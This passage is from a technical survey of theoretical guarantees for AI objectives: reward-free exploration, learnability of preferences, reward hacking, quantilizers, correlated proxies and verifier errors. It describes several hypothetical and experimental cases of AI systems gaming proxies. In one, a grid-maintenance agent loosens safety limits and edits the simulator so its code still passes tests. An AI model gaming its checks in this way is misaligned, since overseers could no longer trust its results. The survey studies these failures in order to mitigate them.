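*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the second and fourth rows and finds that reward-free exploration needs less data than exploring again for each task once there are more tasks than states. Compared with collecting data for a fixed list of N tasks, it needs less only when ln N is greater than S, the number of states. For 1,000 states, N would need 435 digits, so the fixed list is the better choice whenever the tasks can be written down in advance. An adversary who can choose only from that list gains nothing by seeing the data first, because the guarantee holds for all the listed tasks at once.

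The comparison changes once the factors of H are included. If an episode has 10 steps, the total reward ranges from 0 to 10 and the reward-free bound becomes a trillion episodes. The bound for a list becomes 14 billion, plus a second term that matters less as ε shrinks. In Li and colleagues' result, that term is H⁶S⁴A⁴/ε, or 10^23 episodes. Ridel and Cohen reduce it to H⁴S²A/ε, or a trillion, but at this accuracy the proven bound for the list is still no smaller than the bound for every possible reward. It becomes smaller when ε falls below 1/H, and the reduction approaches its full size only around 1/(SH), which is 0.0001 here.

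*Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states both results for any number of rewards, and each term includes a power of the logarithm of that number. Ridel and Cohen note that at coarse accuracies there is still a gap between their bound and the best lower bound they know of, so the robot may need far fewer than a trillion episodes. All these figures are also for the hardest environment with 1,000 states, and a real warehouse is probably much easier.

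A further assumption is that someone eventually tells the agent the exact reward function. *Task-agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and Singla, 2020) studies agents that only receive noisy samples of each task's reward, such as whether a user clicked on a recommendation. It proves that the number of episodes needed for N tasks must grow at least in proportion to log(N)H²SA/ε², so no finite number is enough for an unlimited number of tasks. Each new task has its own table of unknown rewards, and with enough tasks, some of the samples will be misleading by chance. A company that learns its customers' objectives from ratings is in this position, so even perfect knowledge of the warehouse would not give it a uniform guarantee over unlimited customers.

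### When a safety constraint is one more reward

These results concern performance. An ε-optimal policy earns nearly the maximum reward, but if the reward omits some kind of harm, the policy may cause a great deal of that harm.

A developer can treat a safety constraint as one more reward if the constraint limits the expected total of a cost that depends only on the states and actions the agent records. Suppose the cost is 1 when a robot hits someone, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. The expected total cost is then the probability of a collision in an episode. The robot can estimate this probability from the same data it uses to estimate the expected total of any other reward, and look for a policy with high reward and an acceptable collision rate.

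*A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) shows that any reward-free method can solve problems with such constraints using negligible extra data. *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) finds that the data needed grows only by a factor logarithmic in the number of constraints, compared with the best bounds for problems without constraints. With reward-free data, a regulator could add a constraint after exploration has finished. But if the robot's record of the warehouse doesn't include where people are, no cost function can express a limit on collisions.

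The required accuracy depends on the constraint. An ε of 0.1 is fine for a total reward between 0 and 10, but useless for a collision limit of 1 in 1,000 episodes. Reducing ε to 0.0005 would multiply the main term of the bound by 40,000. This method cannot guarantee that the robot will *never* hit anyone, because finite data cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one.

The method also fails if the constraint applies during exploration, because to serve every reward the agent tries every action in every state it can reach reasonably often, including dangerous ones. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (2022) studies the separate problem of exploring safely and finds, as its title indicates, that the safety requirement adds very little to the number of episodes. Any such result requires some prior knowledge of what is safe.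 Without it, an agent facing the two switches has no first action it knows to be safe.

### Learning which answer to prefer

Developers of language models usually have to infer the objective from people's judgments of particular answers. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) ask which families of objectives a system can learn from such judgments. Their system generates several answers to a prompt and learns to select a good one, without retraining the language model.

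A reward function in this setting marks every answer to every prompt as good (1) or bad (0), and the true reward function belongs to a known class. A *reference policy*, such as a pretrained language model, produces answers, and for almost every prompt each answer is good with probability at least γ. In training, the learner receives m prompts, each with a *slate* of k correctly labelled answers from the reference policy. It then receives a new prompt with a fresh, unlabelled slate and must select a good answer.

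A class of reward functions is *alignment learnable* if, for any γ, ε and δ, there are finite values of k and m with which the learner, with confidence at least 1 − δ, selects a bad answer on at most a fraction ε of prompts. The same k and m must suffice for every reward function in the class, every distribution of prompts and every reference policy that meets the γ condition. The guarantee is therefore uniform over objectives, while the error is averaged over prompts, as in PAC learning.

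The slate has to be large enough to contain a good answer. If γ is 0.2, all k answers are bad with probability at most 0.8^k. For an error of 5%, the algorithm of Hanneke and colleagues uses slates of 19 answers, so the chance that a slate has no good answer is at most 1.4%.

The number of training slates needed depends on the *alignment dimension*, which is the largest number of answer pairs that a class of reward functions can shatter. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt. The class shatters a set of pairs if, whichever answer we pick from each pair, some reward function in the class marks all our picks as good and all the other answers as bad. Hanneke and colleagues prove that a class is alignment learnable exactly when its alignment dimension is finite.

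The VC dimension, which concerns single answers instead of pairs, can be much larger than the alignment dimension. Suppose there are infinitely many possible prompts and answers differ only in length. Each customer either accepts every answer up to a cutoff length or accepts every answer above it. A customer's cutoff can vary freely from prompt to prompt, but they favour short answers on every prompt or long answers on every prompt. For any set of 200-word answers to different prompts, every combination of accepted and rejected answers matches some customer, so the VC dimension is infinite. The alignment dimension is 1, because customers can differ on which answer in a pair they prefer, but no customer prefers the shorter answer in one pair and the longer answer in another.

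This class is easy to learn. One pair with a good and a bad answer shows the learner which kind of customer it is serving. From then on, it selects the shortest or the longest answer on the slate, without needing to find the cutoffs.

If a customer can favour short answers to some prompts and long answers to others, in any pattern, the alignment dimension is infinite. The customer's judgments about one prompt then don't help predict which answer they will favour for another.

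### Comparing answers in a tournament

The usual approach is to learn a reward function from the labels and then select the answer that it rates highest. Hanneke and colleagues show that this can fail even when the alignment dimension is 0. In a version of one of their examples, each prompt has two possible answers, a refusal and a full reply. Refusals are always good, while full replies may be good or bad in any pattern. A learner could choose the refusal whenever the slate contains one and otherwise choose the full reply, which must be good if the slate contains any good answer. But a learned reward function that fits the training data perfectly may mark full replies to new prompts as good. It then rates both answers equally, and if the system breaks the tie by choosing the full reply, it may select a bad answer.

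A more cautious learner could choose an answer only if it is acceptable under every remaining candidate reward function. This works in the refusal example, but in a slightly larger class the two answers swap roles on one unknown prompt. Any new prompt could be that exception, so no answer is acceptable under every candidate. The cautious learner therefore fails, even though the class is learnable and its alignment dimension is still only 1.

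The algorithm that always works learns to compare answers:

1. From each training slate, it picks two answers at random. If one is good and the other bad, it keeps the pair as a training example. Otherwise it discards the pair.
2. It trains a *comparator* on these pairs to predict which of two answers is the good one.
3. On a new slate, it compares every answer with every other, gives a point to the winner of each comparison, and selects an answer with the most points.

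Suppose a slate has 4 good and 15 bad answers, and the comparator is right about every pair of one good and one bad answer. Each good answer beats all 15 bad ones, so it scores at least 15 points. Each bad answer loses to every good one and can beat only the other 14 bad ones, so it scores at most 14. The winner must therefore be good, however the comparator judges pairs of good answers or pairs of bad ones.

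A slate of 19 answers contains 171 pairs, and an error on any mixed pair could spoil the result, so the algorithm needs a comparator whose error on random pairs is at most 0.025/171, or about 0.015%. By the union bound, the chance of any such error on a new slate is then at most 2.5%. The number of training slates needed is proportional to k²(d + ln(1/δ))/ε, apart from logarithms. With the constant set to 1, an alignment dimension of 1 and 95% confidence, this formula gives about 29,000 slates. A reference policy that is half as likely to give good answers needs slates about twice as long, and so about four times as many of them.

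The proof that a finite dimension is necessary resembles the no-free-lunch argument. Suppose the class shatters d pairs, with d at least 4mk². For each pair, a coin toss decides which answer is good, and the reference policy draws uniformly from the answers in all the pairs. The training data contains at most mk answers, so it reveals at most mk of the coin tosses. With probability at least 3/4, a new slate contains only answers from pairs that don't appear in the training data, and any selection from it has a one-half chance of being bad. The average error is therefore at least 3/8. For some reward function in the class, the error is at least 1/8 with probability at least 2/7. If the alignment dimension is infinite, the class shatters enough pairs for this argument to work for any m and k the developer chooses.

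The analysis generously assumes that the labels are always correct, that the true reward function is in the class, and that people label every answer on a slate. Developers often collect only a comparison between two answers. Hanneke and colleagues conjecture that the same dimension may apply when each training prompt has only one labelled answer. They leave open the cases of graded rewards and of preferences in place of labels.

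### An unknown number of exceptions

Suppose a customer favours short answers except on a finite number of prompts, where they favour long ones. If there are at most n exceptions, the alignment dimension is n. If the number of exceptions is finite but has no upper limit, the dimension is infinite, so no sample size is enough for every such customer. A nonuniform guarantee might still be possible, as it is for polynomial filters.

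Hanneke and colleagues do not consider nonuniform guarantees. The answer below is an inference from their theorems, not a published result.

Suppose a class is a countable union of classes R_1, R_2, ..., each with a finite alignment dimension. The developer splits the labelled slates into two parts and runs the tournament algorithm on the first part once for each of the first several classes, which gives one selector per class. The developer then uses the labels in the second part to check whether each selector chose good answers, and keeps the selector with the fewest errors. As the data grows, the developer considers more classes.

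If the true reward function is in R_n, the nth selector eventually becomes accurate. Testing 1,000 selectors to within five percentage points takes 2,120 slates, the same number as for 1,000 requirements. The selector with the fewest test errors is then at most ten points worse than the best of the 1,000, and more test slates shrink the gap. The number of slates needed depends on n and the dimension of R_n, but not on the distribution of prompts or the particular reference policy. The length of the slates doesn't depend on the class. So every countable union of this kind is nonuniformly learnable.

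The converse follows from the grouping argument used for binary rules, with the coin tosses above replacing the no-free-lunch theorem. When γ is 1/2, the error is 1/16 and the confidence is 3/4, any group of reward functions that an algorithm can learn from at most m slates must have an alignment dimension below 4mk².

The customer with finitely many exceptions is therefore learnable, but nobody can say in advance how much data is enough. Customers whose preferences follow no pattern across infinitely many prompts are not learnable even in this weaker sense, because no countable list of classes with finite dimension includes them all.

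### Agreement on many unrelated tasks

A reward-free data set is efficient because all the objectives share one environment. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, considers objectives that may have nothing in common and measures how much people and AI systems must communicate to agree about them.

The setting has M tasks and N agents, some human and some AI. Each task has D possible states and an objective that gives every state a value from 0 to 1. One task might be harmlessness, with states that describe everything relevant about a conversation. Each agent starts with some private information and its own beliefs about which states are likely. The agents then exchange messages and update their beliefs. They succeed if, on every task, any two agents' expected values for the objective differ by at most ε, with probability greater than 1 − δ.

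Nayebi proves that, in the worst case, any method of communication needs a number of bits at least proportional to

M · N² · log(1/ε),

even if the agents are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power. From this he draws a "No-Free-Lunch" principle, according to which encoding all human values is intractable and people must prioritise a smaller set.

The formula alone doesn't support such a strong conclusion. For a million tasks, five agents and an ε of 0.01, it gives about 166 million bits, or 21 megabytes, if the constant is 1. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only if the number of tasks is astronomically large, for example if every state of a complex environment needs its own objective. Whether human values involve that many tasks is an empirical question outside the theorem's scope.

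The amount of data needed grows in proportion to M because the proof in the first version of *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025) builds its hard case from tasks that don't overlap, so progress on one doesn't help with another. This is like testing 1,000 requirements on 1,000 different populations, each of which needs its own sample. If the tasks share structure, as most human preferences probably do, the worst case may not apply. The factor N² comes from requiring every pair of agents to agree. If each AI system only has to agree with one human overseer, the number of pairs grows in proportion to N.

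A stronger lower bound replaces log(1/ε) with Dν + log(1/ε), where ν measures how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are. D can be enormous, since a hundred yes-or-no features give about 10^30 states. But this bound covers only methods where the agents first construct a shared set of initial beliefs in a particular way and each bit of a message has a limited influence on what the others believe, so it doesn't show that every method of reaching agreement requires more communication as D grows.

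Nayebi also gives a procedure that always reaches agreement, using a number of messages of order

M · N² · D + M³ · N⁷ / (ε²δ²).

Achieving a given confidence takes much more data here than in exploration. The procedure gives each task a share δ/M of the allowed failure probability, as the union bound requires. In exploration, the data needed depends on the logarithm of that share. Here it depends on the inverse square, which contributes a factor of M² for each of the M tasks, or M³ in total.

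For agents with limited computing power, the time Nayebi's procedure takes can grow exponentially with D. He also constructs a case in which agents that estimate one another's beliefs by sampling need exponentially many samples, because their initial beliefs differ only slightly on a rare state. He concludes that reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what people wanted, is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces, and that oversight should concentrate on the states that matter most for safety.

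The recommendation is sensible, but the example is weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests. When objectives range from 0 to 1, a tiny difference in initial beliefs changes an objective's initial expected value by a similarly tiny amount at most. The rare state matters if it is so harmful that this scale understates the harm, and then the developer needs a separate requirement for it. Agreement doesn't guarantee safety either, since the people and the AI systems could all agree on a wrong estimate.

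## Limiting harm when the true objective is unknown

The exploring agents in the previous section eventually received the true reward function. Often nobody can write that function down, so developers train a system on a *proxy objective* instead. For example, a company might reward a delivery robot for each parcel it delivers, although the company also cares about broken goods and frightened pedestrians. Many possible true objectives fit the same proxy, so a safety guarantee has to cover all of them, even when the environment is fixed and known.

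### Proxies that never mislead

In the strictest sense, a proxy is safe if raising it can never lower the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, study when such proxies exist. Write J_1(π) for the total true reward that policy π can expect, and J_2(π) for its total proxy reward. The two rewards are *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains some π and π′ with

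J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′).

Two rewards are *equivalent* if they rank all policies in the same order, and a reward is *trivial* if it gives every policy the same value. A pair of rewards is never hackable if the two are equivalent or if either is trivial. But designing an equivalent proxy requires knowing how the true reward ranks every policy, and a trivial proxy gives the system no information about which policies are better.

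Some proxies between these extremes look safe. Suppose the delivery robot has three policies:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 10 | 1 |
| Wait in the depot | 8 | 0 |
| Break the parcel | 0 | 0 |

The proxy gives waiting and breaking the parcel the same reward, but it never ranks two policies in the wrong order, so the proxy and true reward are an unhackable pair. If the robot can also choose at random, it could deliver the parcel 10% of the time and break it 90% of the time. This policy has a proxy reward of 0.1, which is higher than the proxy reward for waiting, and a true reward of 1, which is far lower than the true reward for waiting. The pair is therefore hackable once random policies are allowed.

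Skalse and colleagues prove that this always happens if the policy set contains an *open set*, which means that the set includes some policy whose action probabilities we can all adjust slightly in any direction without leaving the set. The proof uses *visit counts*, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of its visit counts, so each nontrivial reward has one fixed direction of steepest improvement. For two such rewards, let u_1 and u_2 be arrows of length 1 in their directions of steepest improvement. If the arrows differ, a small move along u_1 − u_2 raises the first reward and lowers the second. The rewards are therefore unhackable only if the arrows coincide, and then they are equivalent.

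Therefore, if a family contains two nontrivial objectives that rank the policies differently, every nontrivial proxy is hackable for at least one of them. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum, or only policies that are almost deterministic, doesn't avoid this, because those sets also contain open sets. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem with a different argument that also covers errors in an agent's model of its environment.

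With a finite set of policies, by contrast, an unhackable proxy does exist. If we gradually change a copy of the true reward into its negative, every strict ranking of policies has to flip along the way. At the first flip, two policies tie. The reward at that point is an unhackable proxy because it no longer distinguishes those two policies but hasn't reversed any ranking.

The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts, which is not quite enough. If all the visit counts lie on one line, a proxy that ties two policies with different counts ties all the policies, so it is trivial. The visit counts of any two policies lie on a line, as do those of "always go left", "always go right" and a coin toss between them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the missing condition that the visit counts must not be collinear.

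The positive result is hard to use because its construction starts from the true reward, which the developer doesn't have. It also requires a finite policy set, but training usually adjusts a system's action probabilities continuously. The negative result is less serious than it sounds, because the definition of hackability counts reversals that are tiny or that no training process would reach. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking," and conclude that developers should limit either the set of policies or the amount of optimisation.

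### Choosing at random from the best

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* limits optimisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of the idea, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of an agent that must make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer needs a *base distribution* over actions, such as the trades that human traders make. It ranks the actions by their proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the base distribution, and samples an action from that fraction. With q = 1 it imitates the traders, and as q shrinks it approaches an optimiser.

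Let b(a) be the base probability of action a, and let c(a) ≥ 0 be its hidden cost, meaning any harm that the proxy leaves out. Discarding all but a fraction q of the distribution raises the probability of each remaining action by a factor of at most 1/q, so the quantilizer takes action a with probability P(a) ≤ b(a)/q. Its expected cost is therefore

Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (b(a)/q) · c(a) = (1/q) · Σ b(a)c(a),

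which is 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution.

Suppose one trade would crash the market at a cost of a million, and human traders make it with probability one in a billion. The expected cost of imitating them is 0.001. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes the trade with probability at most one in 100 million, so its expected cost is at most 0.01. If the trade has the highest proxy score, an optimiser makes it every time, at an expected cost of a million.

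The proof uses no information about c, so the same policy and multiplier work for every nonnegative cost function. But the multiplier applies to the base cost, which varies with the cost function. To get a single bound for the whole family, the developer has to assume that the base cost is at most some k, which gives k/q. This bound could be poor even if the base distribution is human behaviour, because ordinary actions may have large harms that are offset by equally large benefits, and a quantilizer could keep the harms while losing the benefits.

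A developer can get a similar bound by drawing N actions from the base distribution and taking the one with the highest score. Language model developers call this method *Best-of-N*. Each draw produces action a with probability b(a), so action a is chosen with probability at most N · b(a), and the expected cost is at most N times that of the base distribution. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that Best-of-N performs optimally on one standard measure if N is well tuned, but remains susceptible to reward hacking. The paper proposes a version that stays closer to the original model and keeps its performance from falling as N grows.

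### Why no strategy does better

A strategy's cost is highest when all of the hidden cost falls on the action with the largest ratio P(a)/b(a), and this worst-case cost equals that ratio times the base cost. To keep the multiplier at or below 1/q, a strategy must give each action a probability of at most b(a)/q. To get the highest proxy score under this limit, it must give the best-scoring action as much probability as allowed, then the next best, until the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting strategy is a quantilizer. Apart from ties in the scores, any other strategy with the same expected score has a higher worst-case cost.

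The differences can be large. Suppose there are 100 actions, equally likely under the base distribution, with proxy scores from 1 to 100.

| Strategy | Average score | Worst-case multiple of base cost |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate | 50.5 | 1 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.5 | 75.5 | 2 |
| Toss a coin: take the best action or imitate | 75.25 | 50.5 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.1 | 95.5 | 10 |
| Always take the best action | 100 | 100 |

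The coin toss between optimising and imitating scores slightly less than quantilizing with q = 0.5, and its worst case is 25 times as bad.

### Many steps

The bound weakens quickly if an agent quantilizes each of many steps separately. Suppose a six-digit code switches off an alarm, and the base policy presses keys at random, so it enters the code once in a million attempts. Each digit has probability 0.1, so an agent that quantilizes every key press with q = 0.1 always presses the highest-scoring digit. If the proxy scores each correct digit highest, the agent enters the code every time. Each step multiplies the probability by 10, so the six steps together multiply it by a million. In general, quantilizing T steps separately gives a multiplier of up to (1/q)^T.

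Quantilizing whole sequences keeps the multiplier at 1/q, so the agent would enter the code at most once in 100,000 attempts. But the agent then has to compare entire plans, and there may be far too many of them. The multiplier also stays at 1/q if the tasks are independent and the total harm is the sum of the harm from each step. The alarm example doesn't meet the second condition, because no single key press does any harm.

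*Quantilal control* is a compromise for Markov decision processes. It assumes that the hidden cost is a sum of penalties that depend only on the state at each step. The worst-case multiplier is then the largest ratio, over all states, between how often the policy visits a state and how often the base policy does. If the base policy's average penalty is at most η, a *quantilal* policy maximizes

expected reward − η · (largest ratio of visits).

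An agent can compute such a policy in time polynomial in the size of the decision process, so this is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. In the alarm example, quantilal control works if the state records whether the alarm is off, but not if it records only the last key pressed, because then no penalty on states can represent the harm.

### When to optimise, quantilize or imitate

The quantilizer bound assumes that anything missing from the proxy can only make an action worse. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) also considers hidden benefits. An action's true performance is its proxy score plus a *hidden reward*, which may be positive or negative. The base distribution comes from human demonstrations, and its average hidden reward is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may forget to warn against a mistake in the instructions,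 but doesn't often make that mistake when demonstrating.

The table applies Carey's theorems to the 100 actions above, with k = 1. Each entry is the best guarantee on average true performance.

| Hidden reward of each action | Optimise | Quantilize, q = 0.1 | Imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0, no lower limit | 0 | 85.5 | 49.5 |
| At least −20, no upper limit | 80 | 75.5 | 49.5 |
| At least −80, no upper limit | 20 | 15.5 | 49.5 |
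| No limit in either direction | None | None | 49.5 |

Quantilizing is best in the first row, where losses can be enormous and there are no hidden benefits. In the second and third rows, an adversary can give all ten top actions the maximum loss and put compensating benefits on the 90 actions the quantilizer never takes. An optimiser suffers the same loss but starts from a higher score, so quantilizing is never the best choice in these rows. Whether to optimise or imitate depends on the size of the possible loss.

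Only imitation has a guarantee in the last row, because every other strategy takes some action less often than the demonstrators do. An adversary can give that action a huge benefit and the other actions huge losses, so that the average over the demonstrations still looks acceptable.

Carey also tested quantilizers on three video games with flawed proxies, such as rewarding a simulated hopping robot for leaning forward. In all three, agents that optimised the proxy gamed it, and quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did much better than imitation in the hopping game, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of these was pinball, the only one of the three games with a theoretical guarantee for quantilizers. That guarantee is for an exact quantilizer, while Carey's agents were neural networks that learned from a limited number of recorded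 games (380 for pinball).

### Proxies that correlate with the true objective

A developer can assume that the proxy is a reasonable guide to ordinary behaviour, instead of limiting the hidden cost. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) assumes that the proxy and the true reward are correlated (r > 0) over the states and actions that a base policy visits. For human drivers, high average speed correlates with short commutes. When the researchers trained autonomous cars in a traffic simulator to maximize average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic move freely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation carried no information about it.

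Their theorem gives a lower bound on how much a new policy improves the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter one by finding the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation. Let g be the policy's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, with all gains measured in standard deviations of the reward under the base policy. Then

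gain in true reward ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

The *chi-squared divergence* χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It is the ratio of each state-action pair's frequency under the new policy to its frequency under the base policy, averaged over the new policy's behaviour, minus 1. For a quantilizer that makes a single choice, χ² = 1/q − 1. Both bounds guarantee an improvement under the same condition, g > √(1 − r²) · χ.

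Applied to the 100 actions with a correlation of 0.8, the tighter bound gives these results:

| Strategy | Proxy gain | χ² | Worst-case change in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilize with q = 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | +0.39 |
| Quantilize with q = 0.1 | 1.56 | 9 | −0.29 |
| Always take the best action | 1.71 | 99 | −4.51 |
| Choose in proportion to (score − 1) | 0.58 | 0.34 | +0.47 |

So even with a correlation of 0.8, quantilizing with q = 0.1 could reduce the true reward. If the correlation is below 0.5, no quantilizer guarantees an improvement for these actions. The gentler strategy in the last row guarantees one for any positive correlation r. Its probabilities increase linearly with the proxy score, so by the definition of correlation, its gain in true reward is exactly r times its proxy gain. This calculation applies to a single choice among actions. In an environment with many steps,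 the agent may be unable to produce the required visit frequencies.

The assumption is convenient because people can rate a sample of ordinary behaviour and estimate the correlation. But a sample can miss a rare disaster. Suppose the true reward has a standard deviation of 1 without the market-crashing trade. That trade adds about 1,000 to the variance, so the real correlation is below 0.04, however well the proxy tracks the true reward on other trades. A sample of 10,000 trades would almost certainly miss it, so the estimated correlation could still be 0.8. The quantilizer bound also covers this trade, which adds at most 0.01 to the expected cost when q = 0.1.

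The theorem also doesn't cover behaviour that the base policy never produces, and an adversary can make the true reward for such behaviour arbitrarily low. Liu and colleagues found that some trained policies still visited states and actions of this kind, and excluded those runs when calculating worst-case rewards.

### Staying close to a base policy

Developers who train language models on human feedback already penalize departures from a base model, usually with the *KL divergence*, which averages the logarithm of the frequency ratio. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that the χ² divergence is safer because it grows much faster when a policy does something the base policy rarely does.

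The trade that crashes the market shows how much the choice matters. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a largest ratio of 10, a χ² of 9 and a KL divergence of about 2.3. If the developer imposes only one of these limits, a policy could make the trade with the following probabilities:

| Limit | Highest probability of the trade | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of at most 10 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |
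| χ² of at most 9 | 0.0095% | 95 |
| KL divergence of at most 2.3 | 13% | 130,000 |

Penalties in current practice compare a policy's actions with the base policy's in each state, which leaves the same gap as quantilizing each step separately. In a simulator of diabetes patients, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step eventually pushed typical glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on actions alone can guarantee a bound on the true reward, and propose comparing how often the policies visit each state instead.

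In the diabetes simulator, where scores closer to zero are better, the base policy scored −72.6 on the true reward, and optimising the proxy without any penalty gave −599.0. The best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4, no better than the base policy, while a χ² penalty on state-action visits gave −47.6. Training on the true reward gave −43.4. Penalties on visits also beat penalties on actions in the three other environments where the two differ. But Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by its effect on the true reward, which a real developer couldn't measure.

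Liu and colleagues avoid this by choosing the correlation that gives the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for the traffic simulator and 0.9 for the diabetes simulator. Their policies had better worst-case returns than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. However, the assumed correlation defines the family of true rewards that the guarantee covers, and choosing it because the results are good provides no evidence that the actual true reward belongs to that family.

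A penalty for departing from the base policy also limits performance when that policy is poor, but weakening the penalty lets the system exploit the proxy again, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out. One response is to periodically replace the base policy with the current policy during training. In theory, doing this k times leads to the same final policy as dividing the penalty by k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) nevertheless found a significantly higher true reward with these resets than with a single stage of training. This experimental result is encouraging, but it is not a guarantee. Changes can also compound across stages, so if each stage can make an action ten times as likely, three stages can make it a thousand times as likely.

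### Why better behaviour needs more information

Quantilizers limit how much worse a system can get, which is easier than guaranteeing that it will improve. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows how much harder it is to guarantee improvement. It studies language models that learn from an automatic *verifier*, such as a set of tests for computer code. The verifier accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. The family of possible objectives consists of every way of dividing the accepted answers into right and wrong.

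Suppose two programs pass all the tests, and exactly one of them is correct. The training record is the same in either case. Making the first program less likely therefore makes an error rarer in one case and a correct answer rarer in the other. Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the training record can guarantee, for the whole family, that errors become rarer without correct answers also becoming rarer. Neither more data from the same verifier nor a penalty for leaving the base policy helps.

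The correlation assumption avoids this result by excluding some possibilities in advance. Moya and colleagues exclude them with *audits*, which are checks of whether particular accepted answers are correct. They use the audits to adjust training, and prove that at the current policy, a strong enough adjustment makes errors less likely and correct answers more likely. In their experiment with a language model, ordinary training raised the verifier's reward while correctness fell. When they audited only some of the answers, correctness rose.

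## One objective in many environments

Developers can also have the reverse problem, where the objective is settled but the system has to pursue it in environments nobody has examined. For example, a company might reward a delivery robot for receiving no complaints. This proxy works where careful delivery is the only way to avoid complaints, but it fails where the robot can also jam the company's phone line. The reward is the same in both environments, but the robot can reach different outcomes in each.

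### Two baselines for catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much a designer has to communicate before a proxy is safe in an unknown environment. The designer fixes the proxy first. The agent then learns exactly what each policy would lead to and chooses the one with the highest expected proxy reward. Rewards depend only on the outcome, so the theorem doesn't cover objectives that score the actions themselves, such as imitating a person.

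The *contemporary value* is the best expected true reward of any policy chosen without information about the environment or the true objective. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the best expected true reward of an agent that knows the environment perfectly but optimises a reward function unrelated to what anyone wants. A superintelligent robot that maximised an arbitrary function of its camera images would rearrange the world into whatever scene scored highest.

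Marklund and colleagues focus on cases where the primordial value is far below the contemporary value. They call performance catastrophic if the expected true reward is below a threshold between the two. One of their examples is a software agent that maintains the code for an electricity grid, with a proxy that rewards few outages and good results on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so the code still passes. The designer could rule out this loophole after noticing it, but there are too many others to list in advance.

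### How many bits a safe proxy needs

The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the possible environments. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome, V the safety threshold, and v the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. To reach the threshold, the proxy must carry at least

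(1/p) · D(V‖v) bits

of information about the true objective, where

D(V‖v) = V · log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) · log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v)).

D is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities V and v. If the designer builds the proxy from a fixed-length message, such as a file of instructions or ratings, the message must be at least this long.

For a threshold of 0.5 and a v of 0.01, D is 2.82 − 0.49, or about 2.3 bits. The bound equals D if some outcome is always attainable. If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of one in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits.

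The number is so much larger because the designer has to plan for cases where a safe outcome is unattainable. If the agent can't reach the first safe outcome on the designer's list, it moves on to whatever the proxy ranks next, which could be a loophole unless the designer has considered that outcome too. If each outcome is attainable in one environment in a million, independently of the others, the agent goes through a million entries on average to find one it can reach. A list would need about 3 million entries to have a 95% chance of containing an attainable outcome.

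A simplified version of the proof divides the outcomes at random into a million groups, only one of which is available in any given environment. In each group, one outcome scores highest under the proxy. If 1% of outcomes are safe, making these top-scoring outcomes safe half the time takes 2.3 bits of information per group. Information about one group doesn't help with another, so the bits required add up across groups, as they do across Nayebi's unrelated tasks.

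The threshold applies to the expected reward over all environments, so even an average guarantee requires at least this many bits. If the true reward is 1 for safe outcomes and 0 for all others, a uniform guarantee requires an expected reward of 1. D is then log₂(100), or 6.6 bits, and the bound is 6.6 million bits. In this example, the minimum for covering every environment is less than three times the minimum for covering half of them.

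Neither number is large by modern computing standards, since 2.3 million bits is about 0.3 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases to be much worse. They suggest that specifying a single outcome for a software agent might take terabytes and a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But D measures only the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be much less than a full description of it. For D to reach a terabyte, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2^(8 trillion). That is conceivable if an outcome is a complete record of events and almost every possible record is bad, but it has to be assumed because it doesn't follow from the theorem.

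### Whether outcomes have anything in common

The theorem assumes that the true reward of each outcome is drawn independently from one distribution, so learning that one outcome is bad provides no information about any other. With human preferences, however, someone who learns that a blackout in Paris is bad can infer that a blackout in Lyon is bad too. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of what the agent can attain.

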